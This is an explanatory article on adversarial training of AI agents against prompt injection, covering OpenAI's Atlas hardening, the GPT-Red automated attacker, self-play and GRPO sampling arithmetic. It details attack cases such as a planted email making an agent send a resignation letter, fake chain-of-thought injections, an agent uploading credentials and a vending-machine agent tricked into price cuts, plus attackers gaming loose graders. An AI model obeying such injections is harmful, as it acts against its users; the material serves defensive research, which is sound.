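# Adversarial training of AI agents against newly discovered attacks

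## The agent, the attack and the training loop

Adversarial training is a method for making AI agents harder to hijack. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a terminal. The agent reads web pages, messages and files that other people wrote, and an attacker may have hidden instructions in any of them. Developers build their own attacker, usually another language model, to write such instructions. They collect the attacks that work and train the agent to continue the user's task despite them. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the developers can test, release or train further.

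OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Some time afterwards, the user is going away and has the agent write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, it comes across the email, mistakes the instructions for a legitimate order and sends the letter instead of writing the reply.

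### How an email becomes an order

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces more tokens in response. These are either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

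The model therefore acts on the inbox only by producing text that the harness acts on, so anything that changes the model's next output can change what happens to the user's mail. The prompt also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, until the conversation gets so long that the harness condenses it. An email opened at the agent's third step is normally still in the prompt at its thirtieth. In the resignation case, the harness fetches the malicious email through a legitimate tool call and adds it to the same prompt that holds the user's request. The model then outputs a request to write to the chief executive, and the harness carries that out too.

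*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with a similar problem that older software has mostly solved. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database engine can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

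Developers label the parts of a prompt by role. Bolin lists the roles for OpenAI's models, in decreasing order of priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents add a role for tool output, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains, but the model still receives everything, including its own earlier reasoning, as one stream of tokens. An attacker can write a web page that imitates a user's command, and the attack succeeds if the model mistakes the imitation for a real command. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

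The effect of the labels depends on what the model has learned about them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on an automated attacker of the same name, describes the usual approach, which is called the instruction hierarchy. Developers assign each source of text a level of privilege and teach the model to follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. Because the model learns this rule from examples, more and harder examples can strengthen it, but the model may still follow a malicious instruction in an email that is sufficiently unlike those examples.

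### Prompt injection is different from a harmful request

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Wallace and colleagues distinguish two settings. An indirect prompt injection arrives in third-party content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a retrieved document or the resignation email. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the chat types the attack to override higher-priority instructions from the developer or the system. For example, a school's developer might tell a tutoring assistant to give hints and never full solutions, and a pupil might write a message crafted to make the assistant drop that rule. This is an attack because the pupil lacks the authority to change the rule, even though the solution to an algebra problem is harmless.

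Both cases differ from a user asking for something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon. Wallace and colleagues treat attempts to get such help past a model's safety training separately, as content-policy jailbreaks. A model that refuses those requests has done its job, but in an indirect injection the user's request is legitimate. If an agent reads the resignation email and abandons the out-of-office reply, it avoids sending the letter the attacker wanted, but it fails the user and lets anyone who knows the user's address stop it from working. The tutoring assistant should likewise keep giving hints, since refusing all help would defeat the school's purpose in installing it.

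Having the agent ignore every instruction in third-party content would not work either. People use agents to act on what the agents read, such as the installation steps on a web page or a question in a colleague's message. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the task the user set. That is easy for the resignation letter, which has nothing to do with an out-of-office reply, but much harder for a forged invoice when the user has asked the agent to pay the month's bills. OpenAI advises users against broad requests that let the agent take whatever action it thinks necessary, because this makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

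Training therefore has to teach the agent (the defender) both to resist the attack and to complete its original task. Wallace and colleagues reward their defender models for both.

### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training, in the general sense of training a model on attacks made to defeat it, began with image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network that recognises handwritten digits on images they had altered slightly to fool it, and kept making new alterations against the current version of the network; its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into a general form, for an attacker who may change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount:

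$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\,\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} L(\theta,\, x+c,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. Images and labels are drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The attacker's change to the image is $c$, chosen from the set $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer looks for the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

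For agents the same objective takes this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(t)} L(\theta,\, t,\, a)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $t$ for a task together with its emails, pages and files, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the range of tasks users bring. The attack $a$ is a piece of text placed somewhere in that material, and $\mathcal{A}(t)$ is the set of texts and places available to an attacker in task $t$. The loss is high if the agent does what the attacker wanted or leaves the user's task undone. In OpenAI's example, $t$ is the request for an out-of-office reply and $a$ is the malicious email, and the agent fails in both ways. An agent that refused the request would not do what the attacker wanted, but it would still leave the task undone.

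Trainers approximate the inner maximum by searching for a damaging attack against the current weights. They then hold that attack fixed, adjust the weights to do better on it, and search again. Mądry and colleagues cite a classical theorem that justifies the adjustment step when the loss is smooth. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

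The results of adversarial training depend heavily on how good the search for attacks is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on a quick one-step attack that could make large changes to the images, the networks overfitted to that attack's examples and showed no resistance to a stronger attack that took many small steps. Training on the stronger attack worked much better. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the best network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images but only 45.8% under the strongest attack of this kind.

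Someone attacking an image model searches by calculating how each pixel affects the loss. When the target is an agent, a language model usually does the search by writing a candidate attack, observing the result and revising the attack. The set $\mathcal{A}(t)$ also has no clear boundary, because nobody can list every email a stranger might write. A low loss on the attacks found so far therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on the rest.

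### How OpenAI trained the Atlas agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI released the browser to macOS users worldwide and gave Plus, Pro and Business customers a preview of agent mode. In this mode, the agent looks at pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to email, a bank or an employer's files.

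Demonstrations of prompt injection appeared soon after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Fortune (2025) reported one that used buttons with a hidden command to copy text to the clipboard. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, mentions others that needed only a few words hidden in a Google Doc. The browser had launched with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a watch mode meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

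On 22 December 2025 OpenAI announced a security update to the agent, prompted by a new attack class that its own automated attacker had found. An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness with the same strategy, however they are worded. The post does not identify the weakness or make clear whether the resignation email belonged to this class.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as though it had met the injection during its work. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection and try again, several times over. OpenAI counts on its computing power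 and its access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to find attacks before criminals do.

Reinforcement learning suited the purpose because such attacks succeed only after several steps. The resignation email works only if the agent opens it, writes a resignation letter and sends the letter. Most earlier automated red teaming (the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) had produced simpler failures, such as making the agent output a particular string of text or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies not seen in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

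OpenAI then trains updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. The training is meant to teach the agent to ignore the attacker's instructions and do what the user asked. In the resignation example, the agent should read the email and write the out-of-office reply without contacting the chief executive. In December this training produced a new checkpoint of the browser agent, which OpenAI had rolled out to all Atlas users by the time the post appeared.

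The traces of successful attacks also exposed weak points outside the model, in the monitoring, the safety instructions that OpenAI places in the model's prompt, and system-level safeguards. In the resignation letter example, an agent that has fallen for the email still has to send the letter, and a monitor might notice that a letter to the chief executive has no connection with the user's request. OpenAI also designed its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, which would give the user a chance to stop the letter if they read the request before approving it.

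OpenAI also watches for attacks by real adversaries across its products. When it observes a new technique, it can reproduce the technique internally and use it to improve its defences, as it does with attacks from the automated attacker. Attacks from outside are certain to be realistic, but somebody has already used them by the time OpenAI can respond.

The post says much less about results. It gives no success rates from before and after the training, so a reader cannot tell what share of attacks worked on the old checkpoint or on the new one. OpenAI's report of strategies that human testers had missed is some evidence that the search finds new attacks, but it doesn't show how well the training removes them. The resignation letter is a single case, and accounts of it differ slightly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the scenario hypothetical,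 whereas OpenAI presents it as a concrete exploit that its attacker found and that the company then used to harden Atlas. The employee is probably invented and the exploit real, which would make both accounts right.

Outside experts doubted that the loop addressed the root of the problem. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that red teaming and automated searches can catch obvious failures but don't change the underlying dynamic, and that agents lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI does not really dispute this. It concedes in its post that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved, and aims instead to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. Whether the loop achieves this has to be measured, and the post leaves the question open.

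OpenAI has retired Atlas and no longer updates it, according to the company's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that it would close on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. Its agentic functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and to a cloud browser where agents work on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI kept the training method after retiring the browser. Wallace and colleagues report that the company has used a series of increasingly strong automated attackers, the precursors of GPT-Red, in training every production model since GPT-5.2. It used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6.

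## Building an attacker that finds current failures

OpenAI's agents train on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors, so training doesn't fix any weakness these attackers miss. A weak attacker also makes the training look more effective than it is. Suppose the attacker only writes blunt commands to disregard earlier instructions. The agent soon learns to ignore such commands, and the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) falls towards zero. But an email that reads like a routine notice from the personnel department may still work as well as before.

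In the terms of the training objective, the developer has minimised a maximum over the wrong set. If $\mathcal{A}_w(t)$ stands for the attacks that a weak attacker can find in task $t$, it is only a part of the full set $\mathcal{A}(t)$, and so

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_w(t)} L(\theta,t,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(t)} L(\theta,t,a).$$

Training can push the left side close to zero without changing the right side, and the developer can measure only the left. When the success rate falls, the agent may have improved, or the attacker may be missing attacks that would still work. The developer can't tell which from the success rate alone. The image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained on a one-step attack had this problem.

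Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, but not against attacks from a strong automated attacker. An early version of GPT-Red then found what they call fake chain-of-thought attacks. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, its working notes, before it answers or acts. In these attacks, the attacker's text imitates those notes so that the model treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a collection of these attacks. The collection came from an attacker that had specialised in strong examples, so a casual attempt would probably have succeeded less often, but the model's earlier training had clearly not prepared it for this class of attack.

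### What the attacker may edit and see

Before training an attacker, a developer has to choose a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and know. An attacker with more power than real outsiders finds attacks they could not carry out, and one with less misses attacks they will use.

GPT-Red is allowed to edit one tool response or a limited set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one search result when the agent is searching the web, or add or alter a few minor files, such as downloaded market reports, when the agent is making slides. It can't edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, because anyone who can write there can already instruct the agent as if they were the user. OpenAI usually fixes the attack's position in advance, and sometimes also limits its length or requires it to match the tool's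 normal output format.

OpenAI builds the attacker's scenarios from tasks it already uses to train its models. It interrupts the agent at a tool call and lets the attacker edit a designated part of the result. Wallace and colleagues built environments this way for web browsing, email and calendar services, functions that outside developers define, and coding. Whenever OpenAI adds new kinds of task to its models' training, the attacker gets more scenarios to practise on.

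In environments that use images, the attacker has an image generator and must submit only a picture, such as an advertisement on a web page that the agent views as a screenshot. If the picture replaces one the agent needs, it must preserve the facts that the user's task depends on. GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt containing a malicious web address.

GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text of the file or tool response it will alter. This lets it fit its attack to the task more closely than most real attackers could. Someone who sends a malicious email rarely knows what the user will later ask the agent to do.

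GPT-Red also has black-box access to the defender, so it can send inputs and observe outputs but can't inspect the weights. It sees more output than black-box access usually provides. It sometimes sees everything the defender did after receiving the attack, and it often sees the log-likelihoods, which record the probability the defender assigned to each token. Most early attacks fail, and the log-likelihoods show which failed attacks made the harmful action noticeably more probable and are therefore worth refining. Without them, those attacks would look the same as ones that had no effect.

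### How the attacker searches

Many earlier automated attacks used discrete optimisation, in which a program changes a string of tokens piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring the target closer to failure. Wallace and colleagues note that these techniques often need the target's weights and many queries, and that the resulting attacks work poorly on other models. GPT-Red instead revises its drafts based on their results, as human testers do.

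GPT-Red has two tools, a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It saves a draft attack in a file and gives the file's location to the query tool. Software then inserts the draft at the chosen position, runs the defender from there, and returns a record of the run, which can include log-likelihoods and verdicts from other language models acting as judges. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again. Changing a few words uses far fewer tokens than rewriting the whole attack. In some scenarios, the query tool also lets GPT-Red converse with the defender over several turns.

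GPT-Red can use the terminal to automate part of the search. In one test, the defender had to report which of a set of car brands appeared first in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions made the defender report the wrong brand every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another test, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and finding out which group contained the PIN.

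Wallace and colleagues measured how much this kind of feedback helps. They compared an attacker making independent attempts with the same attacker using the query tool, which let each attempt build on earlier ones. The attacker had the same budget in both cases. It was an internal helpful-only model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and its weights stayed fixed. The defender was a model from the GPT-5 series. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, a set of instruction-hierarchy problems in which the attacker writes a low-priority message to try to make the defender break a rule set by a higher-priority one.

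They scored both arrangements by ASR@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. More queries helped in both cases, but the query tool did better for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large. Since the attacker learned nothing between tasks, the advantage must have come from the feedback. Training adds to this advantage. In a separate comparison, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more of them.

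### What earns a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and indirect injections are hard to score. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, explains that the attacker's goal can be anything the user didn't want, even a reply in a different language, so no single grader can cover every goal. Each of GPT-Red's environments therefore has its own goal and check. The goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

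If every judgement is reduced to yes (1) or no (0), the rewards that Wallace and colleagues describe for indirect injections amount to

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = V\,G, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-G)\,U.$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the attack obeyed the restrictions, $G$ is 1 if it achieved the attacker's goal, and $U$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. The attacker and defender need separate rewards because the agent can complete the user's task and still carry out the attacker's goal. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.3-codex correctly answered a question about Apple's accounts and also uploaded the user's login credentials to the attacker. The attacker then earns its reward, and the defender gets nothing for the correct answer.

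If the agent notices the attack and abandons the task, $G$ and $U$ are both 0 and neither side gets any reward. The defender therefore can't do well by giving up whenever something looks suspicious. But the attacker also has no incentive to look for injections that only make agents give up, unless someone sets that as its goal. An outsider might use such injections to stop a competitor's agent from working.

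Direct injections are simpler to score. A program checks whether the defender broke the higher-priority rule, and the rewards for attacker and defender are often zero-sum.

### Rejecting attacks that cheat

An attacker that learns from rewards will also learn any shortcut to them. It might alter parts of the defender's run that no real adversary could reach, such as how the search tool works. Training on these would teach the defender to resist attacks that never happen. OpenAI therefore checks each attack with ordinary programs and language models, and gives invalid ones zero reward.

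GPT-Red is also trained to produce content-policy jailbreaks, which need their own filters. One filter rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden material and only asks for it in another form, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user no materially new information. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

A shortcut can still pass a validity check if the check's rule is poorly written. In one direct-injection task, the defender was not allowed to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program recorded a violation. Such a win inflates the attacker's success rate without revealing any security problem, and a defender trained on many of them might learn to avoid Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities of this kind. They judge their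 validity checks highly effective, but they base this on inspection and give no error rate.

### One round of self-play

So far the defender could have been any fixed model. In self-play, OpenAI trains attacker and defender at the same time, each against the other. Both start as strong reasoning models, and each iteration has seven steps:

1. Draw a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a pool.
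2. Choose a position for the attack, typically a tool call, and a goal that suits the context. Tell the attacker what the threat model allows it to know.
3. Let the attacker experiment with the query tool until it submits a final attack, then discard the trial runs.
4. Check that the attack and the scenario are legitimate. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task from that point.
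6. Compute the rewards, using the checks that belong to this scenario.
7. Update the weights of both models by reinforcement learning.

The trial runs don't count towards the reward. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that worked once by luck during the search has to work again in step five to earn a reward. Over many iterations, this favours attacks that succeed reliably.

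### Evidence that training both sides helps

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play in controlled experiments, again on IH-Challenge. The attacker started from the helpful-only model and the defender from a smaller GPT-5-series model. They first tracked the attacker's success rate against one defender during a long run. It repeatedly rose and dipped as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early in training, and the more elaborate fake chain-of-thought attacks appeared only later.

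A curve like this could also appear if the two models were cycling through strategies without improving, with the attacker forgetting old ones as it learned new ones. To check, the researchers saved checkpoints of both models during training and tested attackers from different stages against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new. If the attacker had been forgetting, its later checkpoints should have done worse against early defenders.

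The researchers also trained an attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it had trained against but was worse against others, and it was more prone to mode collapse, where an attacker keeps repeating one successful strategy.

The experiment most relevant to weak attackers compared defenders trained against three different attackers. The first was a language model with fixed weights that was prompted to attack, the second was a fixed model that could refine its attacks with the query tool, and the third learned through self-play. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. However, training the attacker uses compute that a fixed model doesn't need, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a developer would get by spending that compute elsewhere.

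In early experiments with self-play against a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. The researchers then added more defenders, especially ones highly robust to different types of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them and the attacker had to probe each one for its particular weakness.

They illustrated this with an early GPT-Red run against nine defenders with fixed weights. After training, they replayed the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which Wallace and colleagues read as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to tailor them. That is probably right, though this test alone can't establish it. GPT-Red had selected each attack because it worked on one particular model, and attacks selected this way tend to do worse on other models even if they all follow the same basic strategy.

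Most of these experiments involved rules in a chat rather than agents using tools. The full-size GPT-Red provides evidence that the approach also works on agents.

### GPT-Red at full size

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it in all of the environments against a range of its models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning that turns a recent GPT-5 model into a finished product. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. They mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities, such as following instructions and working interactively in Codex.

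To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built a replica of a public competition from late 2025 in which human red-teamers attacked agents with indirect prompt injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the defender was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red that the model found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

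The gap is large, but some of it comes from being able to query the defender. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the defender, it did about as well as the human competitors. Access to the query tool alone improved its results significantly, and GPT-Red's specialised training improved them further. The post describes the measure as a share of scenarios, while the paper describes it as an average attack success rate, so it is unclear how a scenario that many people attempted and only a few solved counts towards the 13%.

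The paper acknowledges that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. In the replica, GPT-Red received each scenario and goal, so the experiment showed that it was better at attacking a given scenario but didn't test whether it would have thought of that scenario itself.

A harder test used ten held-out tasks in which the attacker had to make a Codex agent leak data. The agent ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which task to work on next and use what it learned on one task in another. In three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

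OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says that it disclosed the vulnerabilities and that tests of new safeguards are under way.

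Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that unfold over several turns, and on content-policy jailbreaks. A low success rate for GPT-Red in these areas would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same rate on text hidden in a tool response.

### Later attackers and other companies

OpenAI has continued the work since July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with a new model in September, says that the company scaled the GPT-Red approach further when training the model. The card also describes jailbreak tests in which half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which had supplied no training data. This helps detect a model that has learned to resist only the attackers it trained against. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model mentions new rounds of testing with the company's latest internal attackers,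 but does not name them or say how they differ from GPT-Red.

Other developers also use adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a common approach, in which a developer rewards a model for resisting attacks from human testers, prompted language models or real adversaries. They argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so models overfit to their patterns. They group a Google paper on defending its Gemini models with earlier work that either prompted a model to act as the attacker or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few environments. These descriptions come from a competitor, and its experiments included no attacker from Anthropic or Google, so the results can't show which developer has the strongest one.

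### Where the developer's advantage ends

OpenAI's attackers can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI calls an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders. A reasoning trace can show whether the agent recognised an injection and dismissed it, overlooked it, or began to obey and then changed course, and each case requires a different revision to the attack. GPT-Red also has access to the log-likelihoods and a training budget that few criminals could match. It can test attacks in private, whereas someone who tests hundreds of variants on a live product may trigger its monitoring. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't use its skills.

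These advantages have not kept outsiders from finding the same attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by researchers outside OpenAI, described the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time. A developer that finds an attack first gains time to train against it, but can't know how long it has before others find it too.

GPT-Red works only through queries, although OpenAI can inspect its models' weights and lists this access among its strengths. Wallace and colleagues regard optimisation methods, many of which use the weights, as complementary to theirs. Such methods might find failures that an attacker writing plausible text would miss.

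GPT-Red's greatest limitation is that people at OpenAI choose the task, the position of the attack and the goal, and limit it to one tool response or a few files. An outside attacker can plant text in several places at once, or pursue a goal that nobody has built an environment for.

The attacks GPT-Red learns to use against a defender also go out of date. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other GPT-5 models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. An attack's success rate therefore applies only to a particular checkpoint, and the developer has to measure it again after each update.

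## Why training puts current failures first

An attacker like GPT-Red can keep producing new attacks, so the developer has to decide which ones the agent should practise on. OpenAI prioritises the attacks that currently succeed. It doesn't explain in its post on Atlas how it does this or which reinforcement learning algorithm it uses, but the arithmetic of a common public algorithm shows why prioritising these attacks makes sense and where it can go wrong.

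### Scoring each attempt against its group

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the workhorse of current training on reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. In adversarial training, the trainer runs the agent several times on the same task with the same attack in place. Each complete run is called a rollout. The agent may write the out-of-office reply in one rollout and send the resignation letter in another. In the simplest case, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the agent resisted the attack and finished the user's task, and 0 otherwise.

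GRPO makes the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more probable and those of worse-than-average rollouts less probable. The size of the push on rollout $i$ depends on its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

GRPO learns by comparing good rollouts with bad ones in the same group. In a group of eight where the agent resists four times and fails four times, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1. If it resists seven times and fails once, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has 0.38. If it resists all eight times or fails all eight times, every reward equals the average, so the top of the fraction is zero for every rollout and the model doesn't change.

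Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one group equals $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the change that makes its successes more probable and the change that makes its failures more probable. For rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.33 when it splits seven to one, and zero when every attempt gets the same reward.

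### What a thousand groups can teach

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $q$ in each rollout, independently of the others, and that the agent always completes the user's task when the attack fails. The chance that a group of $n$ rollouts contains both outcomes is then

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-q^{\,n}-(1-q)^{\,n}.$$

In groups of eight attempts, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time produces a mixed group, containing both successes and failures, 7.7% of the time. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time produces a mixed group 94.2% of the time. At a 99% success rate the figure is 7.7% again, because the formula is symmetric in success and failure.

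Now suppose a developer can afford 1,000 groups, or 8,000 rollouts, and has four attack classes. Three of them succeed 1% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time. If the developer spreads the groups evenly, the expected number of mixed groups is

$$750\times 0.0773+250\times 0.9423\approx 293.5.$$

If the developer assigns all 1,000 groups to the fourth class, about 942 are mixed. About 460 rollouts then go to groups from which the agent learns nothing, compared with roughly 5,650 under the even spread. These wasted rollouts matter more for agents than for chatbots, because a single agent rollout can involve hundreds of tool calls.

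A trainer can also discard unanimous groups after running them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and draws new groups until it has enough mixed ones. Every update then has a learning signal, but the discarded rollouts have already used compute. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial problems, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Choosing attacks by their recent success rate avoids much of this extra compute, because the developer doesn't run the groups that are likely to be unanimous.

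Putting current failures first changes how much compute training takes more than it changes what the agent learns. Even with the groups spread evenly across the four classes, about 80% of the mixed ones come from the fourth class, so GRPO already concentrates on current failures. A developer who wanted equal practice on all four classes would have to counteract this. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called MT-GRPO that does so for models learning several kinds of task. MT-GRPO adjusts the sampling to keep the intended mix, because unanimous groups are much more common on some tasks than on others.

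Unanimous groups are common in practice, at least in mathematics. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 problems, each attempted 64 times by a small language model, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula's assumption of independence made little difference. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with more problems on which every rollout failed performed worse overall, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weaker evidence that such groups hold training back, because a worse model will fail more problems completely, whatever made it worse.

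The fourth class doesn't stay informative for long. Once training has cut its success rate from 30% to 5%, only 34% of its groups are mixed, and another class may now be a better use of compute. Self-play makes part of this adjustment automatically, since the attacker switches strategies when one stops working.

A low success rate doesn't make an attack harmless, though. A criminal who sends an email with a 1% success rate to 10,000 users can expect to hijack about 100 agents. Larger groups would help the agent learn from such an attack. With 64 rollouts per group, 47% of groups would include both successes and failures, but each group would take eight times as much compute as a group of eight. A developer can use success rates to choose the attack whose next rollout will teach the agent the most, but that may not be the attack that would do the most damage.

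### Attacks that always succeed

An attack that succeeds every time gives no training signal either, no matter how large the group is. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a paper on hard reasoning problems, uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a model almost never solves. It proposes giving the model the opening of a correct solution and letting it finish. A longer opening makes the problem easier, so the trainer can adjust the length until the model succeeds some of the time.

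A developer could do something similar with an agent. In the resignation case, the rollout might begin after the agent has read the email and written the first line of the out-of-office reply. Or the attacker could start with a less convincing version of the email and restore the missing details as the agent improves.

The other option is to show the agent what it should have done. Imitation works even if the agent has never succeeded by itself, because the trainer raises the probability of a given correct answer instead of waiting for the agent to produce one. *CoER* (2026), a method for defending tool-using agents, gets correct answers from stronger teacher models and checks that the teachers completed the task safely before the agent learns from them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get correct answers without a teacher. The developer runs the agent on the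 task without the attack, records what it does, and trains it to do the same when the attack is present.

OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 suggests that the strongest attacks may not be essential for training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by average success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They did this to make the test hard, but it also kept the attacks closest to the dead zone out of training.

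### A precedent in StarCraft

Game-playing agents faced the same choice several years earlier. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It learned partly by playing against frozen copies of its earlier selves, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain how they chose its opponents. Picking past versions at random wasted many games on opponents that the agent already beat almost every time. They therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponent $B$ with probability

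$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)},$$

where $x_B$ is the current agent's chance of beating $B$, and the sum runs over all the candidate opponents.
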